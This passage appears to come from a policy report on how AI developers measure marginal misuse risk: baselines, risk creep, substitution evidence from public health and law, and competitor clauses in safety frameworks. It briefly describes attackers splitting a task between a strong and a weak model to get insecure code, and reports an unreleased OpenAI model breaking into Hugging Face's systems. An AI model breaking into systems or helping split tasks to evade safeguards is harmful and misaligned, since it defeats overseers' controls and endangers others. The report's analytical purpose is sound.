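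A single company can also mix the two baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the lowest tier of biological risk if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, but gives no date for that comparison. The middle tier covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Suppose someone publishes an open model that can guide a novice, and OpenAI then builds an equally helpful one. If the open model counts as publicly available information, the new model fits both tiers. A cautious assessor would choose the higher tier, but the definition of the lower one should specify the year used for comparison.

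Companies can also revise a fixed date. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the 2023 date appears only as an example in a footnote. OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework could change its 2021 date. If the new version used 2025 instead, a model could drop below the biology threshold without becoming less capable. A company that changes its date should therefore report its latest model's result under both the old and new dates.

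### Ten small steps

Alaga and Chen mainly worry that, with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. This could happen with the invented job that takes 1,000 hours. Ten people a year attempt it, and the time people are willing to spend is evenly spread, so attempts rise in proportion as the hours fall.

Suppose ten new models come out one after another, and each cuts the time by 20%. Each raises attempts by 25%, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

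| Models released | Hours the job takes | Attempts per year | Rise caused by the latest model | Attempts added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 800 | 12.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 410 | 24.4 | 25% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 210 | 47.7 | 25% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 107 | 93.1 | 25% | 18.6 |

An assessor who compares each of the ten models with the best one already available will report a 25% increase each time. If the company's rule allows increases of up to 30%, it will release all ten. By the tenth model, the job takes about 107 hours and attempts have risen about ninefold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to the story of a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating.

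Stating the increase in absolute terms helps. The tenth model raises attempts by the same percentage as the first, but it adds 18.6 a year, almost twice as many as there were at the start. A limit of five extra attempts a year per model would have stopped the fifth model, which adds 6.1. But absolute increases can also accumulate. A hundred models that each added four attempts a year would all pass, though together they would add 400.

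A moving baseline causes drift only if the rule allows small increases in danger. The European transport principle uses a moving baseline but allows no increase, so the danger should not grow. AI developers would find that rule hard to follow because a more capable model usually helps offenders more, unless better safeguards cancel out the difference.

Small increases are also hard to detect. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the old model and 12.5% with the new one. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an increase from 10% to 50% would take only about 20 people in each group. If each new model raised the success rate by the same proportion as in the first example, an assessor running small trials could find no significant increase ten times in a row while the rate rose ninefold.

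Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline would reveal the rise, but would not predict later increases. In the invented population with few people in the middle, attempts would rise from ten to at most 11 over the first ten releases, but would reach at least 1,000 by the twenty-first, when the job would take about nine hours.

### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers disagree about what it means to harm someone, which matters for the choice of baseline. Some hold that harming people means making them worse off than they were before, others that it means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and others that it means leaving them worse off than they are entitled to be.

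Suppose a patient is losing her sight. In January she can read 50 letters on an eye chart. By December she would be able to read only 20 without treatment, or 60 with the standard treatment. Her doctor carelessly prescribes a weaker drug, and in December she reads 35. She is worse off than she was in January, better off than if she had gone untreated, and worse off than if she had received the standard treatment, which she was owed.

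Someone who thinks of harm as being worse off than before will prefer to compare with a fixed past date. This comparison includes everything the public has lost over ten releases, and it fits the case of people who relied on a task being difficult. But it can lead us to blame the wrong party. The patient's sight got worse because of her illness, and the weaker drug slowed the decline. Similarly, the world may have become more dangerous since 2021 for reasons unrelated to a particular model, or to AI at all.

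Under the "worse than otherwise" account, assessors should compare the world with the new model's release to the world without it. In practice, they often use the best model now available as a stand-in for the world without the release, which leaves open whether offenders would switch to that model. Comparing the world with and without the release shows what a developer would achieve by holding its model back. It gives strange results when any one of several developers would be enough to cause a disaster, as with the three asbestos mines.

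A comment on *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk. If these are risks of the same catastrophe, a second developer raises the total from 80% to 96%, and a third raises it to 99.2%. The third developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, although it would be intolerably dangerous if it were the only one. Each of the three can claim the same small marginal risk by treating the other two as given.

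Under the "worse than owed" account, a new model should be compared with a world in which every developer takes the precautions people are entitled to expect, even if that world has never existed. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that assessors can use hypothetical baselines, such as a more restricted release of the same model. The "worse than owed" baseline works well for the asbestos mines, because the worker was owed clean air at each one. The difficulty is deciding what people are owed. An assessor can measure how novices perform with 2023 tools, but legislators, regulators or courts have to decide how much protection the public is entitled to.

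The three accounts give different figures for the tenth release in the invented example. There are 83 more attempts a year than at the start. There are about 19 more than after nine releases, or none if a rival was about to release an equally helpful model. If adequate safeguards on all ten models would have kept the job at 500 hours, which corresponds to 20 attempts a year, there are 73 more attempts than there should have been. A company deciding whether to release the tenth model needs the figure of 19, while a legislator deciding whether the whole industry needs stricter rules would learn more from the other two.

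### What goes wrong with a fixed date

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard ignores changes in the threats people face, including changes unrelated to AI. It also warns that such a standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may not be able to keep to it without shared rules. The Forum's members have an interest in this argument because they would bear the burden of a fixed standard, but the point about changing threats is sound.

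The comparison should specify what its baseline date fixes. An assessor could imagine the whole world of 2023, with its laws, laboratory prices and spam filters, or today's world with only the AI models of 2023. Anthropic's wording is closer to the second, since it refers to access to AI models. In that case, both sides of the comparison include today's cheaper laboratory equipment, so the assessor does not attribute its effect to AI. OpenAI's phrase "tools available in 2021" is less clear, because "tools" could include laboratory instruments.

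A past baseline also becomes harder to recreate in an experiment over time. Researchers can tell a control group not to use AI, but they can't easily give it the internet of 2021. Search engines now show AI-generated answers, many web pages contain text that AI wrote, and participants may have learned some of what they know from chatbots. A baseline of 2023 models is hard to recreate because companies regularly retire old closed models, as Kapoor and colleagues noted. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, so an assessor could use one from the baseline year as a reference, though it might be weaker than the best closed model of the time.

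Researchers could instead reuse the results of an old control group. That saves money, but the old participants may have differed from the new ones in skill or motivation, and the old task may have been easier.

Even a baseline that researchers can recreate perfectly becomes less useful over time for deciding whether to release another model. Once a model has passed OpenAI's threshold relative to the tools of 2021, equally capable successors will pass it too, so passing it is little evidence that the newest model is more dangerous than the last. In the invented example, withholding the tenth model would prevent about 19 attempts a year, but an assessor who reported only the increase since the start would imply that withholding it would prevent 83.

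That argument is weaker if one company made all ten models and runs them on its own servers, because it could withdraw the earlier models as well and bring attempts back down towards ten a year. The "one more release" framing depends on every earlier release being permanent. This is realistic for open models that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company can reconsider the release of a closed model at any time.

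### Reporting both figures

An assessor can avoid the choice by reporting both the increase since a fixed date and the increase over the best model now available. In the invented example, the assessor would report that the tenth release raises attempts by 25%, and that attempts are now about nine times as high as before the first release. A reader who saw only one figure would misunderstand the situation.

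Adding a comparison with the older tools usually takes a modest amount of extra work. A trial that already has one group using the new model and another using the best existing model needs only a third group using the older tools. An assessor who relies on expert judgment has to ask the experts one more set of questions.

If nobody can recreate the old baseline, an assessor might multiply the increases from successive releases. Ten increases of 25% give a factor of 9.3 over the baseline. But errors multiply too, so if each increase was really 20%, the true factor would be 6.2, and if each was 30%, it would be 13.8. Testing the newest model directly against a preserved old model every few releases would keep the estimate close to the true value.

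A company can report both the increase in risk over existing models and the increase since a fixed date, but the two figures may support different decisions. The company should say in advance which figure will govern which decision, because otherwise it could emphasize whichever looks better. It would make sense for the first figure to inform decisions about a single release, and for the second to determine when the total has become too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing an appropriate base case before deciding whether an increase is minimal or substantial. It also advises setting limits with a margin of safety.

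The margin is especially important when the limit applies to total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. If that risk comes from ten companies' models, no company can do this alone, and nobody can recall any of the models that are open. Governments and developers would therefore have to agree on a limit well below the level they consider unacceptable, and act before the total reaches that level.

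## How should evaluators count help that is already available elsewhere?

A developer that compares its new model with the best one already available assumes that anyone who couldn't get help from the new model would use the existing one. Some people would, but others would not know about it, would not manage to use it, or would lose interest.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to help them forge an invoice, and it refuses. A rival chatbot would help all of them, but only 30 try it, and the other 70 drop the idea. The rival is therefore a substitute for only 30 people, and the refusal prevented 70 forgeries. An evaluator who checks only whether help exists elsewhere will wrongly conclude that the refusal achieved nothing.

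### What makes another source a substitute

Williams and colleagues consider what happens when a developer weakens its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. They list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same, and they doubt all three.

Offenders have to know about the rival model. Information about how a model could help criminals is often not public, and people may stay with a famous model even when an obscure one would help them more. Offenders also have to be able to switch easily. Often that just means opening another website, but an open model may require a powerful computer and some skill to install. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable.

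Raman and colleagues think the remaining condition, that offenders gain nothing from using both models together, is unlikely to hold. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that an attacker can split a job into parts, give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that would refuse the whole job, and give the rest to a weak model with few safeguards. In one of their tests, a pair of models produced insecure code 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 3%. A weak model that is already available can therefore make a strong one more dangerous rather than redundant. For this reason, Raman and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate how models interact.

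The three conditions assume that the two sources are equally good. Usually the alternative is a weaker model, a forum or scientific papers, so an evaluator also has to compare the quality of the two sources. A source that is wrong one time in five may be good enough for an expert who can spot the errors, but not for a novice who can't. The alternative may also be incomplete, because people who write for colleagues leave out what their colleagues already know.

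Scattered material also takes work to assemble. Suppose a task requires ten pieces of information, and a searcher has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 35%. A chatbot that raises the chance for each piece to 99% raises the chance of finding all ten to 90%. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar distinction between a compiled criminal record and the same facts scattered across courthouses.

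Availability elsewhere is no reason to discount harms that nobody is looking for. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to someone who wanted good advice, that person might never have used another chatbot that would have done the same. Williams and colleagues point out that such accidents are likely to increase with the number of people exposed.

### What people do when a method becomes unavailable

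There is little direct evidence on what offenders do after an AI model refuses to help them. But public health researchers have studied for decades whether people switch to another method when one way of doing something dangerous becomes unavailable. Much of this work is about suicide. The comparison here is only about how people respond to an obstacle, since people in a suicidal crisis are not offenders.

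In the early 1960s, gas in British homes was made largely from coal and contained carbon monoxide. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. Over the following years the gas industry switched to other sources, mainly for economic reasons, which removed the carbon monoxide from the supply. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) traces what happened to the number of deaths.

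| England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides involving domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| All other suicides | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

Even if all 324 additional people who died would otherwise have used gas, their deaths offset only about a seventh of the fall. The alternatives were well known, yet most people evidently did not switch. The usual explanation is that a suicidal crisis often passes. Most people who survive one do not later die by suicide.

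This was not a controlled experiment, and other things were changing too. Some people credited the fall in suicide to the Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress, which was opening branches across the country. *Have the Samaritans Lowered the Suicide Rate?* (Jennings, Barraclough and Moss, 1978) compared towns that had a branch with similar towns that did not, and found no difference. Suicide was also rising in most other European countries at the time, which is evidence against a Europe-wide cause. A later analysis by David Gunnell and colleagues found some switching to other methods, mainly among younger people, so the national total hides differences between groups.

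A smaller obstacle may also have reduced deaths. In September 1998 the British government limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack. The drug stayed cheap and legal, so the law added only inconvenience. *Long Term Effect of Reduced Pack Sizes of Paracetamol* (Hawton and colleagues, 2013) compared deaths after the law with the number projected from the earlier trend. It estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter in England and Wales, a fall of 43%, or 765 fewer deaths over about 11 years. Deaths from other poisons did not rise to offset this fall.

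That estimate depends on the earlier trend, for which the study had less than six years of data. Deaths from other poisons and suicides in general were also falling, though adjusting for this changed the result little. Bateman and colleagues reported in 2006 that they found no lasting benefit in Scotland, where the same limits applied. The evidence from paracetamol is therefore weaker than that from gas.

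People switched to heroin when OxyContin, a prescription opioid, became harder to misuse. In August 2010 its manufacturer replaced the tablets with ones that were hard to crush. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths in the United States began to climb the following month. They climbed faster where people already had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. Combined deaths from the two kinds of drug did not fall, because each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

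Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing states. Heroin deaths rose more in states where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010. This comparison makes a nationwide change a less likely cause, but it can't rule out every local change. For example, some states were closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely at about the same time, which may also have pushed people towards heroin.

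The conditions set out by Williams and colleagues partly explain why OxyContin users switched to heroin. Many of them knew about it, dealers already sold it, and it was cheap. But people in the gas case also knew of alternatives. Unlike them, many OxyContin users were dependent on opioids and needed a replacement within hours, and again the next day. Evaluators should add this persistent need to the three conditions.

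Determined attackers may be more like the OxyContin users. After American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993) found in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* that other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations then increased. A terrorist group has a lasting aim and members who can look for another way to pursue it. Members can also share what they learn, so when one finds a substitute, the others can use it too.

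A biological attack would take months, and someone persistent enough to keep at it for that long is more likely to look for another source of help than someone who wants to humiliate a former partner on impulse. But even for a determined person, switching takes time, may mean settling for worse help, and gives the police another chance to notice. Evaluators should therefore estimate what share of each kind of offender would switch, and should not assume that it is 100% for any kind.

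### Legal tests of availability

The exclusion in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, whether or not anyone would use that source. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. That definition has no minimum size, so even a small chatbot that runs on a laptop does not count as an alternative source.

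This last condition matters because without it, one company's careless release could excuse every later model that gave the same information. It is also easy to miss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included it in its fuller description but left it out of its list of the bill's late changes, so the list makes the exclusion sound much wider than it is.

The condition is unclear in some cases. A specialized biology program may not be a foundation model, in which case its output could count as a public source. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, the source could be either the website or the chatbot. If it is the website, the exclusion will cover more information as people publish more AI-generated text.

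The bill does not define "substantially similar form" either. On a narrow reading, the phrase concerns only the facts, so ten facts in ten obscure papers would count as publicly accessible. On a broader reading, it also concerns how the facts are organized, so only something like a comparable guide would count. The broader reading gives the word "form" more meaning and fits better with the first kind of catastrophic risk in the bill, a model's "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. An expert who helps a novice work out why his own experiment failed is giving him information that probably isn't published anywhere.

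Either way, the exclusion covers only information. It does not cover a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, even if textbooks describe the method.

American export controls contain a more demanding test. A company that wants to sell a restricted product abroad can argue that the restriction is pointless because foreign suppliers already sell the same thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, has to assess the claim. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the company has to satisfy four criteria:

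- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the product or can get it from another country. Products that are available only under a similar licence from a cooperating government ordinarily don't count.
- **From a non-U.S. source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **In sufficient quantity.** There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- **Of comparable quality.** It is similar in function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

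A claim that a product is already available abroad needs evidence, such as foreign catalogues, operating manuals, photographs or eyewitness statements. BIS also does not let a company that has been refused a licence use this procedure to supply a country bit by bit until the country has enough of the product to defeat the control. This guards against gradual drift better than assessing each AI model's release on its own.

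Even if a product meets all four criteria, the President can keep the control for national security reasons, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to try to end the availability. The rule therefore treats availability as something people can change. An AI developer could similarly ask a website to take down a version of a model with its safeguards removed, instead of just citing that version as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

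This test is old enough that its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. It also suits machine tools better than software, because one copy of a downloadable model is a sufficient quantity for the whole world. For such a model, the result depends almost entirely on its quality and on whether people can run it. The test does not apply to certain encryption products, which President Clinton moved onto the ordinary export list in 1996. He had determined that exporting them could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad.

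The government tried a different approach in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS introduced these rules partly because AI could give non-experts the instructions and troubleshooting they would need to make chemical or biological weapons cheaply. It therefore treated making an old harm cheaper as a threat to national security.

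But the rule did not control open models, and its controls on closed models depended on which open models had been published. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would rise as more advanced models were published. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence.

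People could also have trained an open model further, up to a limit, without making it subject to the controls. The National Law Review gives the limit as 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. With the same 3 × 10^26-operation model, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25 additional operations.

This makes some sense, because a licence requirement achieves little if a foreign army can download an equally good model. But the rule compared the computing used in training, not what the models could do. A developer with better data or methods can build a more dangerous model with less computing, and the rule would have exempted it. The exemption also didn't depend on whether the people the rule was meant to stop could run the open model. A single open release by any company, including an American one, would have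 lifted the control on every closed model trained with less computing.

The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The government has since controlled exports of particular models instead. It restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

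According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, a later White House framework for voluntary reviews of models' hacking abilities covers only closed models. Reviewing an open model would achieve less, since anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. But developers cite open models as evidence of what help is already available, so knowing exactly what those models can do would still be useful.

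### Replacement coal

A court also examined the economics of the "they'd get it elsewhere" argument in an environmental case, the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau, which manages federal land, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines. Together they produced 230 million tons of coal a year, about a fifth of the American total. Burning that much coal to make electricity releases about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, or roughly 6% of the country's emissions in 2008.

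Federal law required the bureau to compare the effects of granting and refusing the leases. The bureau concluded that the choice made no real difference to the climate, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal if these two closed.

The court rejected this "perfect substitution" assumption for two reasons. First, the bureau had no evidence for it and had not looked at how much coal other mines had, how fast they could dig it up or what it would cost. Second, the assumption contradicted basic economics. The bureau itself had written that the replacement coal would be more expensive, and when coal costs more, power companies burn less of it and use more gas, nuclear or renewable energy.

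A government forecast that the bureau had relied on for other points showed that coal use depended on price. The country used 16% less coal in a scenario where it cost 52% more than expected in 2030, and 7% more in a scenario where it cost 29% less. The bureau replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh any effect of price, but the court found no sign that the bureau had ever calculated this.

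Other mines would surely have replaced much of the coal, but even if they had replaced 90%, the missing 10% would have been 23 million tons a year, which emits about 38 million tons of carbon dioxide when burned.

The court told the bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases, and mining had already begun under three of them. The court did not require a particular economic model, and the bureau could still have approved the leases after admitting that they would increase emissions. The economic point still holds, but a similar challenge might fail today because in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in such cases.

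Adding a source of dangerous help can increase its use by making it cheaper or easier to get, much as opening a coal mine can increase coal use by lowering the price. The comparison isn't exact, because coal gets used up and closing a mine leaves less for everyone, while any number of people can copy an open model. If a good free model already exists, another one can't lower the price. But it can still reduce the time and skill needed, for example by running on an ordinary laptop, answering in the offender's language or making fewer mistakes. A developer who says that its model makes no difference is therefore claiming that it is no better than the alternative in any of these ways, for anyone.

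### Counting what remains

An evaluator can turn all this into four steps. Name the substitute, work out what it would cost this kind of offender, estimate the share who would find it and use it, and calculate the difference that remains. For a group of offenders who would use the new model if they could,

remaining difference = N × [p − (s × q + (1 − s) × r)]

where N is the number of people in the group and p is their chance of success with the new model. The share who would switch to the substitute is s, and their chance of success with it is q. Everyone else either falls back on ordinary tools or gives up, and r is the average chance of success among them.

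Suppose a developer is deciding whether its new chatbot, C, should answer detailed questions about breaking into small businesses' computers. A capable open-weight model, O, came out last year, and someone has since published a version without safeguards.

The developer should name that version as the substitute, rather than "open models" in general, and test it on the same tasks as C. How hard O is to use depends on the offender. A skilled criminal can rent a computer and have O running in an hour. He may prefer O, since no company can read his messages or ban his account. A teenager with a grudge may never have heard of O, and might give up at the first installation error. The evaluator therefore needs a separate row for each group of offenders. The numbers here are invented.

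| | Skilled criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people (N) | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of success with C (p) | 50% | 10% |
| Share who would switch to O (s) | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of success with O (q) | 48% | 6% |
| Average chance for everyone else (r) | 30% | 0.5% |
| Successes if C helps | 10 | 50 |
| Successes if C refuses | 9.4 | 8 |
| Remaining difference | 0.6 | 42 |

The developer is nearly right that its decision makes no difference for skilled criminals, but O's availability hardly matters for novices because most of them would not use it. Overall, C's help raises the number of successful attacks from about 17 to 60.

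Harm depends on the damage each attack does as well as the number of attacks. If a skilled criminal does $1 million of damage per attack and a novice does $10,000, the remaining difference is about $580,000 for the skilled criminals and $420,000 for the novices. A group with a smaller remaining difference in attacks can therefore account for more harm if each of its attacks does enough damage.

The share who would switch is the hardest number to estimate, but a trial could help. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to three groups, all free to use the internet and any other tool they found. The first group would also get C. The second would not get C or be told about O. The third would get O, already installed, instead of C. The gap between the first and second groups is the remaining difference, including the effect of not finding O. The gap between the first and third groups shows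 how much of that difference would remain if everyone had O. Because the first group could use O as well as C, the trial would also measure any advantage from combining the two.

Volunteers may be more or less persistent than real offenders, so the trial would not settle what share of novices would switch to O. But an evaluator can still calculate the limits without knowing that share. The remaining difference would be 20 attacks if every novice switched and 47.5 if none did. The lower limit is above zero because O is less helpful than C. If O were just as helpful, the lower limit would be zero, and the developer's case would depend entirely on how many people would find O.

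The calculation assumes that C does not change how many people try. If C's help would attract others who would not have tried without it, the evaluator should add them as another group whose chance of success without C is zero.

The evaluator also has to repeat the exercise, because a substitute can become easier to use. Suppose someone puts O behind a simple chat window on a free website, and the share of novices who would switch rises from 20% to 80%. The novices whom C refuses then carry out 24.5 successful attacks instead of 8, so the remaining difference for novices falls from 42 attacks to 25.5. C's marginal risk has fallen only because the absolute risk without it has roughly tripled. An evaluator who reported only the marginal risk would present a worsening situation as an improvement.

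## May a developer weaken safeguards because a rival has weaker ones?

A chatbot's refusal to help with a crime still stops people who would not switch to a rival's chatbot that would help. But safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, so a developer with careless rivals may decide its own safeguards are no longer worth the trouble. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

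### From an emergency exception to a general one

Anthropic's original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". The exception was meant for stopping a dangerous rival rather than keeping up with one. The policy's example was a situation in which a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely unless somebody stopped it, and AI could help stop it. Anthropic said it would act only in consultation with governments.

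In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. It could now lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to press the U.S. government to regulate, but it did not promise to check that the increase in risk really would be small.

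OpenAI added such a clause, with stricter conditions, to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

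Safeguards could be only slightly stronger than a rival's and still count as "more protective." If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous attempts and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could lower its own rate to 61%, which would let through 39 times as many attempts as before. Only OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk would prevent this.

OpenAI can also take careless rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on public evidence about other companies' safeguards. The framework does not require rigorous confirmation or an announcement for this assessment.

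Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still allowed itself to use weaker security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This resembles the but-for test in injury law, and it fails in the same way when any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Read literally, it would mean that if two companies' models could each make the same attack possible, neither would be critical, although Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta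 applies the phrase.

There seems to be no public case of a developer weakening its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce such a change, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has not made one. Meta, however, could decide that a model was not critical because a rival's model was just as dangerous, and outsiders might never learn the reason.

In August 2026 OpenAI instead strengthened its safeguards. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another, Astra, seemed like it might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It estimated that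 its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

So a leading developer can accept substantial costs without waiting for its competitors, at least for a short time and after an embarrassing incident. It is less clear that it would do so for a year. OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework may change the clause about rivals.

### Anthropic's new starting point

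Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and replaced the exception with a broader argument about collective action. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

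When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it also gave the practical reason that one company may be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. The research organization RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the world's most capable hacking institutions, and says this level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

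Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, so a rival's weaker safeguards would not justify weakening its own. Many of the stronger safeguards that future models may need are only recommendations.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They point out that the earlier exception for competitors already made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many people thought its promise to pause was binding.

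In the new policy, Anthropic does promise to delay, but only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If *all* competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If Anthropic has no clear lead and even one of those competitors lacks strong safety measures, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

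The policy also has rules for arguments about marginal risk. For each threat, Anthropic must analyze the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own marginal contribution is small. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must also explain:

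- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic's list of later revisions, which runs to July 2026, includes no change to these rules.

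Requiring this approval improves on the 2024 exception, but Anthropic decides when the requirement applies. Williams and Freund worried that the old exception would reward the company for calling its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Under the new rules, Anthropic can avoid the extra analysis by concluding that the industry-wide risk is not high, so it now has an incentive to understate that risk instead.

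### When restraint achieves little, and when it doesn't

The case for these clauses is strongest when the risk is theft. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, four guard them well, and the fifth does not. A foreign intelligence service that wants such a model will steal the fifth company's. The service knows what to look for, can run the model it steals, and needs only one copy. The other four companies may have spent heavily on security without keeping the technology from that service.

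Misuse by ordinary customers is different, because many of them would not switch to the careless rival. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company could tell when the conditions for weakening its safeguards had been met. It would need to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival's safeguards work, and how weakening its own would affect the total.

Companies find the first of these judgments hard even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company might have only press releases and published test scores, which may be exaggerated or based on different methods. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from a model's behaviour.

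A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates its safeguards will be too quick to weaken its own safeguards. Competitive pressure encourages both mistakes. A company that makes the opposite mistake keeps a safeguard it could have dropped, which has drawbacks but is easier to correct.

Even perfect information would not solve the problem for every kind of harm. Accidents such as harmful health advice would still increase with the number of users, and the risks of losing control of a model add up across developers, as the risks from the two careless laboratories do. Williams and colleagues also say that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

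The clauses can also change what rivals do. If every company may weaken its safeguards when one competitor has weaker ones, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would keep its safeguards stronger than that company's, but OpenAI could still weaken them as that company weakened its own. Standards can also decline gradually, as in the example of ten releases that each raised attempts by 25%.

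Some pressures discourage companies from weakening safeguards. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company that removes a safeguard may find it harder to claim in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable, since it had already recognized the danger. Its customers may also trust it less. But these pressures are weaker if nobody outside the company knows about the change.

### Three developers and one catastrophe

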